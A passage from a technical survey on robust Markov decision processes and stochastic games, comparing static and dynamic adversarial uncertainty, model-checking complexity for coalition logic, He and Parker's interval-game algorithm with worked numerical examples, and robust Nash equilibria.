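The right rule depends on what nature represents. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that orders stock without knowing the next day's demand. If nature could react to the order, it would make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Real customers do not know the size of the order, so it is more natural to let demand depend on the current stock but not on the order. Letting nature react to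 the order would be justified if it represented a competitor who could read the order book.

### Choosing once or at every visit

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, compares a static adversary, which keeps the same distribution for a state-action pair, with a dynamic one, which may change it at every visit. Iyengar points out that the dynamic model is not appropriate in many applications, because the true probabilities are fixed and only the estimate is imprecise. However, the backward calculation assumes a dynamic adversary.

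Iyengar proved that both adversaries give a strategy the same value under three conditions:

- The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.
- The agent's strategy is memoryless.
- The agent is maximising a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The set does not have to be convex. One half of the proof is that the static value is at least as high, because a dynamic adversary can do everything a static one can. The other half is that the dynamic adversary gains nothing by switching distributions when the system returns to a state. A memoryless agent behaves as it did before and nature has the same options, so a distribution that was the most harmful on the first visit is still the most harmful. Suilen and colleagues mention a similar result for the probability of reaching a target in Markov chains with interval probabilities.

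The equality can fail when the most harmful choice depends on the past. An example is the earlier coin, tossed twice with a success probability between 0.4 and 0.6, when nature's objective is exactly one success.

| Rule for nature | Nature's best choice | Chance of exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| One bias for both tosses | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The bias may change, on a schedule fixed in advance | 0.4, then 0.6 | 0.52 |
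| The bias may change after nature sees the first result | 0.4 after a success, 0.6 after a failure | 0.60 |

If nature uses one bias p for both tosses, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. If nature follows a schedule with bias 0.4 for one toss and 0.6 for the other, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. If nature sees the first result before choosing the second bias, it can raise the probability to 0.6.

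Iyengar's result does not apply here because the goal depends on both tosses together. Model checkers usually handle such goals by recording the progress so far in the state. The coin toss then takes place in three different states: before any result, after a success and after a failure. A rectangular set lets nature pick a separate bias for each state, so even a static adversary can achieve 0.60. An engineer who believes the coin has a single bias has to use a shared parameter, which makes the set non-rectangular. Suilen and colleagues suspect that temporal logic goals are sensitive to such assumptions, and the coin is a simple example.

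Memory in the agent's strategy has the same effect as memory in the goal. An agent with memory may behave differently on different visits to a state, so the distribution that harms it most may also differ between visits.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, use a delivery drone to show when static and dynamic adversaries are realistic. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so a static adversary is appropriate. A dynamic adversary is the better model for wind, which changes during the flight.

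### Learning about a fixed opponent

An agent may be able to learn what a static adversary chose. Wang and colleagues studied when this makes the backward calculation wrong. In their framework, each side bases its choices on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. Nature is static if it uses the current state alone, though its distribution may still differ between actions, within the limits of the uncertainty set. Combining these options with four combinations of uncertainty set and agent type gives 36 cases. For discounted rewards, the calculation always gives the correct robust value in 31 of them and can fail in the other five.

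| Uncertainty set | Agent's actions | When the calculation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Random or deterministic | Never |
| s-rectangular, convex | Random | Never |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Random | Nature uses only the state, and the agent also uses the time or the history |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | The agent uses more information than nature |

Suppose an agent opens one of two doors every day, and nature has put a prize behind one of them. If the prize is always behind the same door, an agent with memory knows where it is after one attempt and wins on every later day. The backward calculation treats each day as a separate problem and predicts a success rate of 0.5.

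The set here is not convex because it contains only "always left" and "always right". A convex set would also contain their mixtures, including one in which the prize is placed independently each day, left or right with equal probability. If nature picks that mixture, there is nothing to learn and 0.5 is correct.

The calculation can fail for a deterministic agent even if the set is convex. It assumes that nature can always put the prize behind the door the agent will not open, so it predicts a success rate of 0. But a static adversary cannot change its choice each time the agent switches doors, so an agent that alternates between the doors will succeed about half the time.

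Iyengar remarks that memoryless strategies are not optimal against a static adversary and that the best strategies learn. Wang and colleagues' results imply that learning cannot raise the guarantee if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the agent sees the full state. Nature can then fix a single model in which no strategy exceeds the robust value by more than an arbitrarily small amount. Learning can still improve the agent's results in the other models, but those improvements do not affect the guarantee.

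If the backward calculation fails because nature is static and the agent has memory, an engineer can use a learning strategy that Wang and colleagues designed. Its performance approaches the best possible as the discount factor approaches 1, which gives the agent more time to benefit from what it learns.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to let nature use the history even when the environment has no intentions. A real system may depend on variables that the model omits, such as the age of a component. An agent that cannot see these variables observes behaviour that appears to depend on the past, which an adversary with memory can reproduce.

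### Agents that see only part of the state

A robust partially observable MDP combines an uncertainty set with an agent that does not see the full state. Bovy and colleagues define these models as games in which nature may also see only part of the state. Some observations are private to one side and others are public.

Their definition requires the engineer to state two rules. The first, the order of play, determines whether nature sees the agent's latest action. The second, which they call stickiness, determines when nature's choice of a value becomes permanent. A static adversary's choices are permanent from the start and a dynamic adversary's never are, but other cases fall in between. For example, a town may try different positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and then leave them in place, so the probability of detection can vary at first but is constant afterwards.

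Stickiness matters more under partial observation because agents then need memory. If a company's sensor detects only whether the river is low, a reading of "not low" could mean normal or high water. But if the previous reading was "low", the water must now be normal, because in the nominal model it cannot rise from low to high in one step. A good strategy may react differently to the same reading depending on earlier readings, and nature can exploit this by changing its choices.

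Bovy and colleagues show the effect in a small (s,a)-rectangular model with a fixed number of steps. The best reward the agent can guarantee is 66⅔ if nature's choices are permanent and 65½ if nature can change them. Wang and colleagues found no such difference in the best guarantee for discounted rewards under full observation when the uncertainty set is also (s,a)-rectangular.

The order of play can matter much more. In another of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the agent can guarantee only 30 if it moves first, but 150 if nature does. The agent does worse moving first because nature can react to its choice. The agent never sees nature's choice directly, so nature moving first is equivalent to both moving at the same time. This example is fully observable, and as in the one with 55 and 75, one probability affects two actions in opposite ways. When the agent has private observations, its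 actions can also reveal what it has seen, so the timing affects what nature can infer about the state.

To put both rules into a standard game, Bovy and colleagues add to each state a record of the values that nature can no longer change. If the agent moves first, each round has three steps:

1. The agent picks an action on the basis of its observations.
2. Nature sees the action and picks probabilities that agree with the record.
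3. Chance picks the next state, and the game adds any newly permanent values to the record.

They used this game to prove that a best guarantee exists for any fixed number of steps. The question is open for discounted rewards over unlimited time.

Bovy and colleagues also classified six earlier methods for robust partially observable MDPs. Four let nature change its choices and see the agent's latest action, and two allow neither. In one of the four, the problem statement describes a single fixed but unknown model, while the algorithm solves the game in which nature can keep changing its choices. Values from the two groups are not comparable, even for the same uncertainty set. A guarantee against the stronger nature also holds against the weaker one, but not the reverse. In the example above, an engineer who computed 150 would promise five times what the agent can guarantee against a nature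 that reacts.

### Coalitions with limited memory

Berthon and colleagues study partial observation in systems with several agents. They write their specifications in PATL, a probabilistic version of the coalition logic ATL. Each agent in the coalition sees only its own observations and has a memory of at most b modes.

A finite-memory strategy is a finite automaton with three rules. The first sets the initial mode based on the first observation, the second sets the next mode based on the current mode and observation, and the third selects an action based on the current mode and observation. In a deterministic strategy, no rule involves chance. An automaton can represent any strategy that depends only on the last k observations by using one mode for each possible sequence of recent observations.

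Without the limit on memory, model checking PATL is undecidable (no algorithm can solve it in general), and model checking ATL is undecidable even in systems without chance. For deterministic strategies, the limit avoids this problem by making their number finite. In the river example, a company with two actions, two possible sensor readings and two modes can choose from 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 deterministic automata. With four modes, it can choose from about 268 million. Trying every automaton quickly becomes impractical, but checking a single one can be easy.

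Berthon and colleagues' definition gives every agent its own observations, but their proofs are for opponents who see the full state. A coalition that succeeds against these opponents also succeeds against less informed ones, but a failure may be due to the opponents knowing more than any real agent would. This assumption also keeps the computation manageable. For a single decision-maker who sees the full state, checking whether every strategy reaches a target with at least a given probability takes polynomial time. If the decision-maker has no memory, does not randomise and sees only part of the state, the problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

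### The complexity of robust coalition logic

Berthon and colleagues consider three kinds of perturbation: separate errors of up to ε, a fixed number of shared parameters, and any number of shared parameters. The table gives upper bounds on the complexity of two problems. "Reachability" is the problem of deciding whether the system reaches a target with a given probability for all strategies of all agents and all allowed probabilities. "Coalition logic" covers all PATL formulas with bounded memory.

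| Perturbation | Reachability | Coalition logic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of up to ε | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Fixed number of parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any number of parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ᴿ |

The names stand for classes of problems:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time.
- **NP ∩ co-NP** contains those with quickly checkable proofs for both "yes" (NP) and "no" (co-NP).
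- **Σ₂ᴾ** contains questions of the form "is there a short x such that, for every short y, a quickly checkable condition holds?" Equivalently, it is what NP becomes if the checking algorithm can consult a solver for NP problems.
- **∀ℝ** contains questions about whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real values of their variables. A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, though the known methods may take exponential time.
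- **Σ₃ᴿ** allows statements with three layers: "there are real numbers such that, for all real numbers, there are real numbers for which the inequalities hold".

The coalition logic bounds in the first two rows apply only to deterministic coalition strategies, although the opponents may randomise. This restriction matters when agents choose at the same time, as in the number-matching game. The bound in the last row also covers randomised coalition strategies.

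The proofs for the first two rows begin with formulas in which no coalition operator contains another. The coalition's automaton is a short certificate for a "yes" answer. Once it is fixed, only the opponents and nature have choices left, so checking it is one of the reachability problems in the middle column. Deciding such formulas is therefore in NP, both for ε-errors and for a fixed number of parameters.

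The complexity rises to Σ₂ᴾ because of nested formulas, such as "company 1 can bring about a state from which company 2 alone can keep the water from becoming low". For these, the algorithm guesses which coalition claims are true and checks its guesses with an NP solver.

Berthon and colleagues tried to prove the problem Σ₂ᴾ-hard by encoding logical formulas in which an opponent assigns truth values to the variables. The encoding failed because the opponent sees the full state and can give the same variable different values in different parts of the formula.

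### Errors that change with the agent's memory

A similar freedom appears in the proof for ε-errors. When the algorithm fixes a coalition strategy with several modes, each state of the system splits into one copy per mode. The proof treats the result as an ordinary ε-perturbed MDP, in which each copy can have its own errors. But the formal definition fixes the transition probabilities for the whole run, so they should be the same in every copy of a state.

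The difference can change the answer. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and hides the result. The coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent then bets on heads or tails and wins if the bet is right. If the bet is wrong, the agent loses with probability exactly 0.5, and otherwise the machine tosses again.

An agent that always bets on heads wins with probability at least 0.4/(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.571. An agent with two modes can alternate between heads and tails. If the coin has one fixed bias, this strategy wins with probability at least 0.617, reached when the bias is 0.4. If the bias may depend on the mode, nature can pick 0.4 in the mode where the agent bets on heads and 0.6 in the mode where it bets on tails, and the minimum winning probability is again 0.571.

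With a threshold of 0.6, the coalition strategy works in every fixed model, but a procedure that gives each mode its own errors would reject it. Such a procedure never accepts a strategy that fails in some fixed model. False rejections of this kind do not occur for memoryless coalitions. The method for shared parameters also avoids them, because the same parameter can appear in every copy.

### One strategy for all models or one for each

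Berthon and colleagues describe their aim as finding strategies that achieve a goal despite errors in the probabilities. In symbols, this is ∃σ ∀P ∀τ, where σ is the coalition's strategy, P the transition probabilities and τ the opponents' strategy. Their formal definition, however, requires the formula to be true in each allowed model separately. Since the existence of a strategy is part of the formula, this amounts to ∀P ∃σ ∀τ, which lets the coalition use a different strategy in each model. The definition in a shorter earlier paper, *Robust Strategies for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2025), has the same form.

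In the river examples, the order makes no difference because always treating is company 1's best strategy in every model. It matters in the example with rewards of 50 and 100. Suppose these figures are percentage chances of reaching a goal, and the agent must use a deterministic strategy. If the agent chooses its action after learning x, it can guarantee 75% by choosing a when x is below 0.5 and b otherwise. If it must choose a single action for all x, it can guarantee only 55%. With a threshold of 60%, the formal definition therefore gives "yes" and the informal description gives "no".

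The proofs are for the version with a single strategy. For ε-errors and a fixed number of parameters, the algorithm first guesses the coalition's strategy, then checks it against all models and all opponents. For any number of parameters, the quantifier order in the proof is explicitly ∃σ ∀P ∀τ. The reachability results hold for both readings because they concern all strategies and all models, and the order of two "for all" quantifiers does not matter.

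Each order suits a different situation. A single strategy is necessary when nobody will know the true probabilities before the system starts. A separate strategy for each model is enough if the operator can measure the conditions first, as when the drone's operator checks the weather before each flight. Suilen and colleagues point to another order in parameter synthesis, which asks whether there are parameter values for which all strategies meet the requirement. This order suits a designer who can set the parameters.

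The single-strategy version gives the weaker assurance for claims that an agent lacks an ability. Berthon and colleagues, for example, require that an attacker has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2. Suppose the attacker can make one attempt by either of two routes. One route succeeds with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.05, but the designers do not know which is which, so there are two possible models. An attacker who also does not know can toss a coin and succeed with probability 0.175 in both models, and any other strategy does worse in one of them. No single strategy reaches 0.2 in both models, so the network counts as secure under the order used in the proofs. But an attacker who knows the network will take the better route and succeed with probability 0.3.

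The formal definition handles this case correctly because it requires the attacker to have no successful strategy in any of the models. A computer can in principle check this version too, since it translates into a statement about real numbers, but Berthon and colleagues' complexity bounds do not cover it. Until someone extends those bounds, an engineer can allow for an attacker who knows the model by requiring every attack strategy to fall short of 0.2 in every model.

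## Computing the worst case against opponents and nature together

He and Parker developed an algorithm that computes what a coalition can guarantee when the other agents are hostile and the transition probabilities are uncertain. It applies to interval concurrent stochastic games, in which two sides choose actions at the same time and each transition probability has its own lower and upper bound. Each side may be one agent or a coalition, and both see the full state. They presented it as an extension of PRISM-games at TACAS, a conference on verification tools, in April 2026.

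As before, player 1 wants a quantity X to be large, σ and τ are the strategies of players 1 and 2, and P is a transition function from the uncertainty set U. Here U contains every transition function that respects the intervals. The robust value V(s) is the highest expected value of X that player 1 can guarantee from state s, or get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, whatever τ and P are.

### Merging the opponent with nature

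Player 2 and nature both minimize X, so a single player who picks both τ and P can make X exactly as small as the two of them can together. This lets He and Parker turn the robust problem into an ordinary game with known probabilities, which they call the adversarial expansion.

The merged player needs a point in the game at which to make nature's choice. For each state s and joint action a, the expanded game has an extra state (s, a), which records that the players have just chosen a in s. One step of the original game becomes two:

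1. In s, both players choose their actions, and the game moves to (s, a) with certainty.
2. In (s, a), player 1 waits while the merged player picks a distribution that respects the intervals, and chance draws the next state from it.

The extra states carry no reward, so every path is worth the same as before.

In the river example, suppose the water is normal, only company 1 treats its wastewater, and the probabilities of high and low water may each lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The merged player needs only two of the infinitely many possible distributions, 0.45 for high and 0.55 for low or the reverse, because the expected value is linear in the probabilities and so is always lowest at a corner of the set. Restricting the player to corners keeps the expanded game finite, and finite games are determined for the objectives that He and Parker consider. They conclude that the robust value exists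 and equals the value of the expanded game.

Since nature sides with player 2, only player 1's guarantee holds in every model. Company 2 can limit company 1's chance of high water at the next step to 0.45 if nature helps, but in the nominal river company 1 can secure 0.5 whatever company 2 does. A guarantee for company 2 requires solving a separate game in which nature sides with company 1.

### Nature can move first or last

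In the expanded game, nature moves after seeing both actions. He and Parker proved that the value stays the same if nature must fix all the transition probabilities before play begins:

sup over σ, inf over τ, inf over P, of E[X] = inf over P, sup over σ, inf over τ, of E[X].

The proof swaps the order of choices twice. Because the expanded game is determined, its value stays the same if the merged player commits to τ and P before player 1 chooses σ. Fixing P leaves an ordinary game between players 1 and 2. This game is also determined, so player 1 can again choose σ before player 2 chooses τ, also without changing the value.

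For these games, the robust value is therefore the lowest value of any exact game in the set. Player 1 could not guarantee more by learning the true probabilities before choosing a strategy.

The result assumes that the game has finitely many states and actions, that the players see the full state, and that they can randomise. It also assumes that nature's choices for different states and joint actions are independent, a condition called (s,a)-rectangularity. The example of the attacker with two routes, one with a success probability of 0.3 and the other 0.05, does not meet this last condition, because the probability for one route determines the probability for the other. If each probability could independently lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3, nature would choose 0.05 for both, and knowing the model would not help the attacker in the worst case.

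### The robust Bellman equation

Under these assumptions, the robust value satisfies one equation for each state:

V(s) = max over σ₁, min over σ₂, of { r + Σ σ₁(a₁) σ₂(a₂) × [min over p ∈ U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)] }.

The outer sum runs over all joint actions a = (a₁, a₂), and the inner sum over all next states s′.

The inner sum is the expected value of the next state under distribution p. Nature minimises it separately for each joint action, which is possible only because the uncertainty set is rectangular. The players pick their actions in this state with probabilities σ₁(a₁) and σ₂(a₂), so the joint action has probability σ₁(a₁)σ₂(a₂). The term r is the expected immediate reward. For reachability, r is 0 and target states have the value 1.

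Robust value iteration solves these equations by repeated substitution. For reachability, it starts with a value of 1 for target states and 0 for all others, and recomputes every state's value from the previous estimates. Suilen and colleagues describe the single-agent version, where the outer part of each equation is a maximum over actions. When two players choose simultaneously, the outer part is a matrix game.

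In each round, He and Parker's program finds nature's worst distribution for every state and joint action, uses the results as the entries of one matrix game per state, and solves those games. It does this without building the expanded game.

### Finding the worst distribution

Suppose a joint action can lead to three successors, whose current values are 0, 0.5 and 1. For each successor, the table shows the probability interval, the nominal probability and the probability nature chooses in the worst case.

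| Value of successor | Interval | Nominal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The algorithm sorts the successors from lowest to highest value and gives each its lower probability bound. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The successor worth 0 gets another 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 goes to the successor worth 0.5, and the successor worth 1 stays at its lower bound.

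The expected value is then 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, compared with 0.55 for the nominal probabilities. Nature cannot lower this value further, because any other change within the intervals would move probability from a less valuable successor to a more valuable one, or leave the result unchanged.

This set of distributions has six corners, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors. The algorithm finds the worst corner without listing the others, and sorting dominates its running time.

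Suilen and colleagues give a similar method for L1 balls. Nature adds half the allowed error to the probability of the least valuable successor and takes the same amount from the most valuable ones. If the allowed error is 0.2, the nominal probabilities above become 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25, and the expected value is 0.45.

### Solving the matrix game

Suppose that player 1 chooses between actions a and b while player 2 chooses between c and d. If they choose a and c, the next state is one of the three successors above, with uncertain probabilities. The other joint actions lead with certainty to the successor worth 0.5 or the one worth 0. With nature's worst distribution, the matrix is:

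| | Player 2 picks c | Player 2 picks d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks a | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 picks b | 0.5 | 0 |

If player 1 picks a with probability x, the expected value is 0.5 − 0.1x against c and 0.5x against d. These are equal at x = 5/6, so player 1 can guarantee 5/12, or about 0.417.

In the nominal model, the top-left entry is 0.55, so player 1 should always pick a, which guarantees 0.5. Under the worst-case probabilities, this strategy guarantees only 0.4. The robust strategy raises that guarantee by occasionally picking b.

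However, the robust strategies are not necessarily the best replies to each other in every model. In this example, player 2's robust strategy picks c with probability 5/6. If the nominal probabilities are correct, player 1's robust strategy earns about 0.521 against it, but always picking a earns about 0.542. This example contradicts a theorem stated by He and Parker, that optimal strategies in the expanded game form an equilibrium in every model, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. The robust value is unaffected, because player 1's strategy still secures at least 0.417 in every model.

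### When to stop

With a limit of k steps, k rounds of the calculation give the exact value. The worst distribution may change from round to round. Suppose one successor reaches the target at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails, while another reaches it with certainty but needs two steps. If one step remains after the transition, the slower successor is worth 0, so nature gives it as much probability as possible. If two steps remain, the slower successor is worth 1, so nature shifts probability to the other, which is worth 0.5. Because nature can use different probabilities on different visits to the same state, the result may be too cautious if the true probabilities are fixed.

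Without a time limit, the program stops when the largest relative change between iterations is small. He and Parker acknowledge that this rule does not guarantee any particular accuracy. A classic game with no uncertain probabilities shows how far off the result can be. A player is hiding and wants to run home, while an opponent has a single snowball. In each round, the player hides or runs and the opponent waits or throws. The player loses by running when the opponent throws, and gets home by running while the opponent waits or by hiding while the opponent throws. If the player hides and the opponent waits, they play another round.

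The value of this game is 1, because the player can make the risk of being hit as small as desired by running with a small enough probability in each round. But if V is the current estimate, the next one is 1/(2 − V), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When two successive estimates first differ by less than a millionth, the estimate is about 0.999, so the remaining error is about a thousand times the last change.

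For reachability, such errors do not overstate what player 1 can guarantee. The estimates rise towards the true value, so apart from rounding errors, player 1 can guarantee at least the final estimate. That estimate would be misleading as evidence that an attacker trying to reach the target cannot do better, because the true value may be higher.

The snowball game also shows that a best strategy need not exist. No strategy guarantees exactly 1, since the opponent can throw in the first round when player 1 might run. The lemma by He and Parker that each player has an optimal memoryless strategy therefore does not always hold for goals without a time limit, although player 1 can still come arbitrarily close to the value.

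Computing an expected total, such as time or damage, takes an extra stage. Cycles with no reward could prevent the calculation from converging to the right answer, so the program first replaces zero rewards with a small positive number. It then starts a second calculation from the resulting overestimate, using the original rewards.

### Running times

He and Parker tested the program on existing benchmarks for exact games. They allowed every probability other than 0 and 1 to vary by up to 1/257 in either direction for the Aloha communication protocol and up to 0.01 for the other models. They used a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory. The table compares running times for some of the zero-sum games, in which the two sides have opposite goals.

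| Model | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming, 4 channels and 12 slots | 1,623 | 1.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Robot coordination, size 12 | 20,450 | 16 s | 32 s |
| Service providers, size 4 | 104,897 | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
| Aloha, size 4 | 413,035 | 226 s | 292 s |
| Aloha, size 5 | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |

He and Parker report that solving a model with intervals takes less than twice as long as solving it without them. The jamming model in the first row slightly exceeds this, but its running times are so short that the difference hardly matters. The largest Aloha model was faster to solve with intervals because the calculation stopped after 327 rounds instead of 343.

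Running time depended more on the number of actions than on the number of states. In the Aloha models, each side has only one available action in nearly all states, so most of the matrix games are trivial. In the service provider model, one side has up to 16 actions and the other has up to 8. At size 6, with about 715,000 states, this model took 11 hours to solve, with or without intervals.

The same ε can lower the guaranteed probability much more in a larger model, because errors accumulate along longer paths. In one of the robot benchmarks, a robot must reach its goal without a collision, whatever the other robot does, and the number of steps allowed equals the size of the model. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability fell from 0.81 to 0.77 at size 4, from 0.66 to 0.58 at size 8, and from 0.52 to 0.42 at size 12.

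Increasing ε never raises the robust value, but it does not always increase the running time. In experiments by He and Parker on a game between robots with separate goals, where ε had to stay below 0.05, running times were often shortest when ε was very small or close to its limit. A larger ε gives nature more options to consider in each round, but it also makes the values of different states more alike, which can reduce the number of rounds.

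In the intrusion detection benchmark, a defender tries to minimise expected damage. Over 100 rounds, He and Parker report a value of 60.80 for the exact game and 59.25 for the interval game. But the exact game is one of the models that the intervals allow, so the defender's worst case cannot be below 60.80. The lower figure is consistent with nature opposing whichever side wants the quantity to be large, here the attacker. A guarantee for the defender would require nature to increase the damage instead.

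### When a player controls the uncertainty

So far, nature has chosen the transition probabilities against player 1. Under controlled uncertainty, which He and Parker also consider, player 1 chooses them. The algorithm is the same except that it sorts the successors from highest to lowest value. In the example with three successors, the best distribution is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, with an expected value of 0.7.

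In *Polytopal Stochastic Games*, Castro and D'Argenio (2025) suggest using controlled uncertainty when the opponent does not know exactly what the player can do. For example, a robot's designers may be able to choose its motor settings within a range that its opponents know only roughly. If nobody can choose the probabilities, the result is an optimistic estimate, not a guarantee.

The value of every exact game in the set lies between the adversarial and controlled values. In the nominal river, company 1 can guarantee a 0.5625 chance of raising the water from normal to high within three steps. Suppose that every probability other than 0 and 1 may be wrong by up to 0.05, and that company 2 is hostile throughout.

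In the worst case, the chance is 0.45 from normal water with one or two steps left, and 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 from low water with two steps left. The chance from normal water with three steps left is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.09 ≈ 0.50. In the best case, the first two figures are 0.55 and 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, and the chance with three steps left is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.165 ≈ 0.62. The value of the game therefore lies between about 0.50 and 0.62 for any true probabilities within these limits.

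He and Parker suggest interpreting such bounds as confidence intervals. This is justified if the intervals for the transition probabilities come from data and hold simultaneously with a known confidence level, but an arbitrary ε has no such level.

### Linear constraints in turn-based games

Intervals cannot express some simple relationships between probabilities, such as "a robot is about as likely to slip left as right". Castro and D'Argenio allow any polytope of distributions, which is a set defined by linear equations and inequalities, but the players in their games take turns.

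In their example, a robot tries to cross a field before another robot catches it. Each square has a slope and a terrain quality q between 0 and 0.5, and a higher q makes the outcome of a move more uncertain. On flat ground with q = 0.2, the probability that a command succeeds is at most 0.8, and the probability of slipping left must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of slipping right. The same limits apply to slipping forwards and backwards.

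The constraints need to be chosen carefully, because an adversary will exploit any gap in them. As printed, the inequalities set no positive lower limit on the probability that a command succeeds. The terrain can therefore make every command fail, with a 0.25 probability of slipping in each direction. An engineer would have to add a positive lower limit to rule this out.

The engineer assigns control of the uncertainty to one of the players. In this example, the pursuer picks the probabilities for both robots' moves, so the terrain always disadvantages the robot trying to cross.

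Castro and D'Argenio also reduce the problem to a finite game by considering only the corners of each polytope. They prove that both players have deterministic, memoryless optimal strategies for reachability and several kinds of reward. A polytope can have exponentially many corners, but deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is still in NP ∩ co-NP, as it is for turn-based games with exact probabilities.

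### Linear programming for a single agent

A single linear programme can solve an ordinary MDP with discounted rewards. Its variables are the values V(s), which it minimises subject to V(s) ≥ r + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every action a, where γ is the discount factor.

The obvious robust version is not linear. It requires V(s) to be at least the minimum of the right-hand side over all allowed probabilities, so the probabilities and the values are both variables, and the constraint multiplies them together. Reversing the inequality does not help, because the constraint then needs to hold for only one action per state, and the set of solutions may not be convex.

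*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives an exact linear programme for (s,a)-rectangular sets with linear constraints. The programme encodes a complete run of robust policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between computing the worst case for the current strategy and switching to better actions. The objective weights earlier stages much more heavily than later ones, which ensures that every stage is correct in the optimal solution. The programme yields both the robust value and all optimal memoryless strategies.

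The size of the programme depends on how many updates policy iteration can take. Let T be the smallest whole number for which γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2. Zhong and Ye show that until the strategy is optimal, every T updates permanently eliminate at least one suboptimal action. With 100 states and three actions in each, at most 200 actions can be suboptimal. For γ = 0.9, T is 29, so the algorithm needs at most 5,800 updates. For γ = 0.99, T is 528 and the limit is 105,600.

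Zhong and Ye also prove that, for a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for intervals, L1 balls and Wasserstein balls, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the model and not on how many digits its probabilities have. Extending this result to all sets with linear constraints would settle the open problem of whether linear programmes can be solved in strongly polynomial time, because any linear programme can be rewritten as a robust MDP of this kind.

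Their results also cover turn-based games. They represent each of the opponent's states as a state in which the agent has only one action, and the opponent's options become the corners of that state's uncertainty set, so nature chooses the opponent's moves. He and Parker do the reverse and treat nature's choices as moves of the opponent.

This does not work when the players choose at the same time, because nature would see the agent's action and the opponent does not. A more basic obstacle is that the value of such a game can be irrational, while a linear programme with rational coefficients always has a rational optimal value. Suppose two players each pick 1 or 2. If both pick 1, player 1 receives a reward of 1 and they play again, with later rewards counting half as much. If both pick 2, player 1 receives 1 and the game ends. If they differ, the game ends without a reward. The value V satisfies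 V² + 3V − 2 = 0, so it is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56. This is irrational, so no linear programme with rational coefficients can have it as its optimal value.

### Limits of the interval algorithm

He and Parker's program handles two players or two coalitions. In a zero-sum problem with more agents, an engineer has to group them into two sides, the coalition and everyone else. Games in which the two sides have separate goals need a different calculation.

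Because the intervals are independent, the program cannot take account of shared causes, so its guarantee for the parametric river would be too cautious.

Graph preservation also prevents nature from removing a transition completely. Suilen and colleagues mention that methods from statistical model checking avoid this requirement for interval MDPs. In a game, the engineer can instead make blocking the transition one of the opponent's actions, since the model allows a transition to exist for some joint actions and not for others. If the opponent can see player 1's action before deciding whether to block, the model needs an intermediate state in which only the opponent moves.

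## Robust equilibria among self-interested agents

Companies, drivers and most computer programs pursue their own goals, which rarely include harming others. An engineer who knows those goals can assume that only the environment is hostile, and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that the agents have no reason to abandon. A robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium despite errors in the transition probabilities.

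### Agents with their own payoffs

A profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

In the river example, suppose that the water is normal, that high water at the next step is worth 1 to each company, and that treating wastewater costs a company 0.48. Let h be the probability of high water when only one company treats. The table gives company 1's payoff first, then company 2's.

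| | Company 2 treats | Company 2 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 treats | 0.52, 0.52 | h − 0.48, h |
| Company 1 discharges | h, h − 0.48 | 0, 0 |

In the nominal model, h is 0.5, so treating raises the chance of high water by 0.5 whatever the other company does. This is worth more than the cost of 0.48, so the only equilibrium is for both companies to treat.

An equilibrium gives weaker protection than the coalition guarantees of earlier sections. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several players may gain by changing together, and one player may still deviate by mistake. For example, if company 2 discharges because its plant has broken down, company 1's payoff falls from 0.52 to 0.02.

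### Equilibrium in every model

He and Parker call a profile σ a robust Nash equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every model of the uncertainty set U. Let uᵢ(σ, P) be player i's expected payoff in model P. The condition is

uᵢ(σ, P) ≥ uᵢ(σ′, P) for every player i, every model P in U, and every profile σ′ that differs from σ only in player i's strategy.

In games with many steps, they require this from every state, including states that the players would reach only after somebody had deviated.

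Such a profile may not exist, even if every model has its own equilibrium. Suppose h can take any value between 0.45 and 0.55. The equilibria without randomisation are as follows.

| h | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | Both treat, or both discharge |
| 0.50 | Both treat |
| 0.55 | Exactly one company treats |

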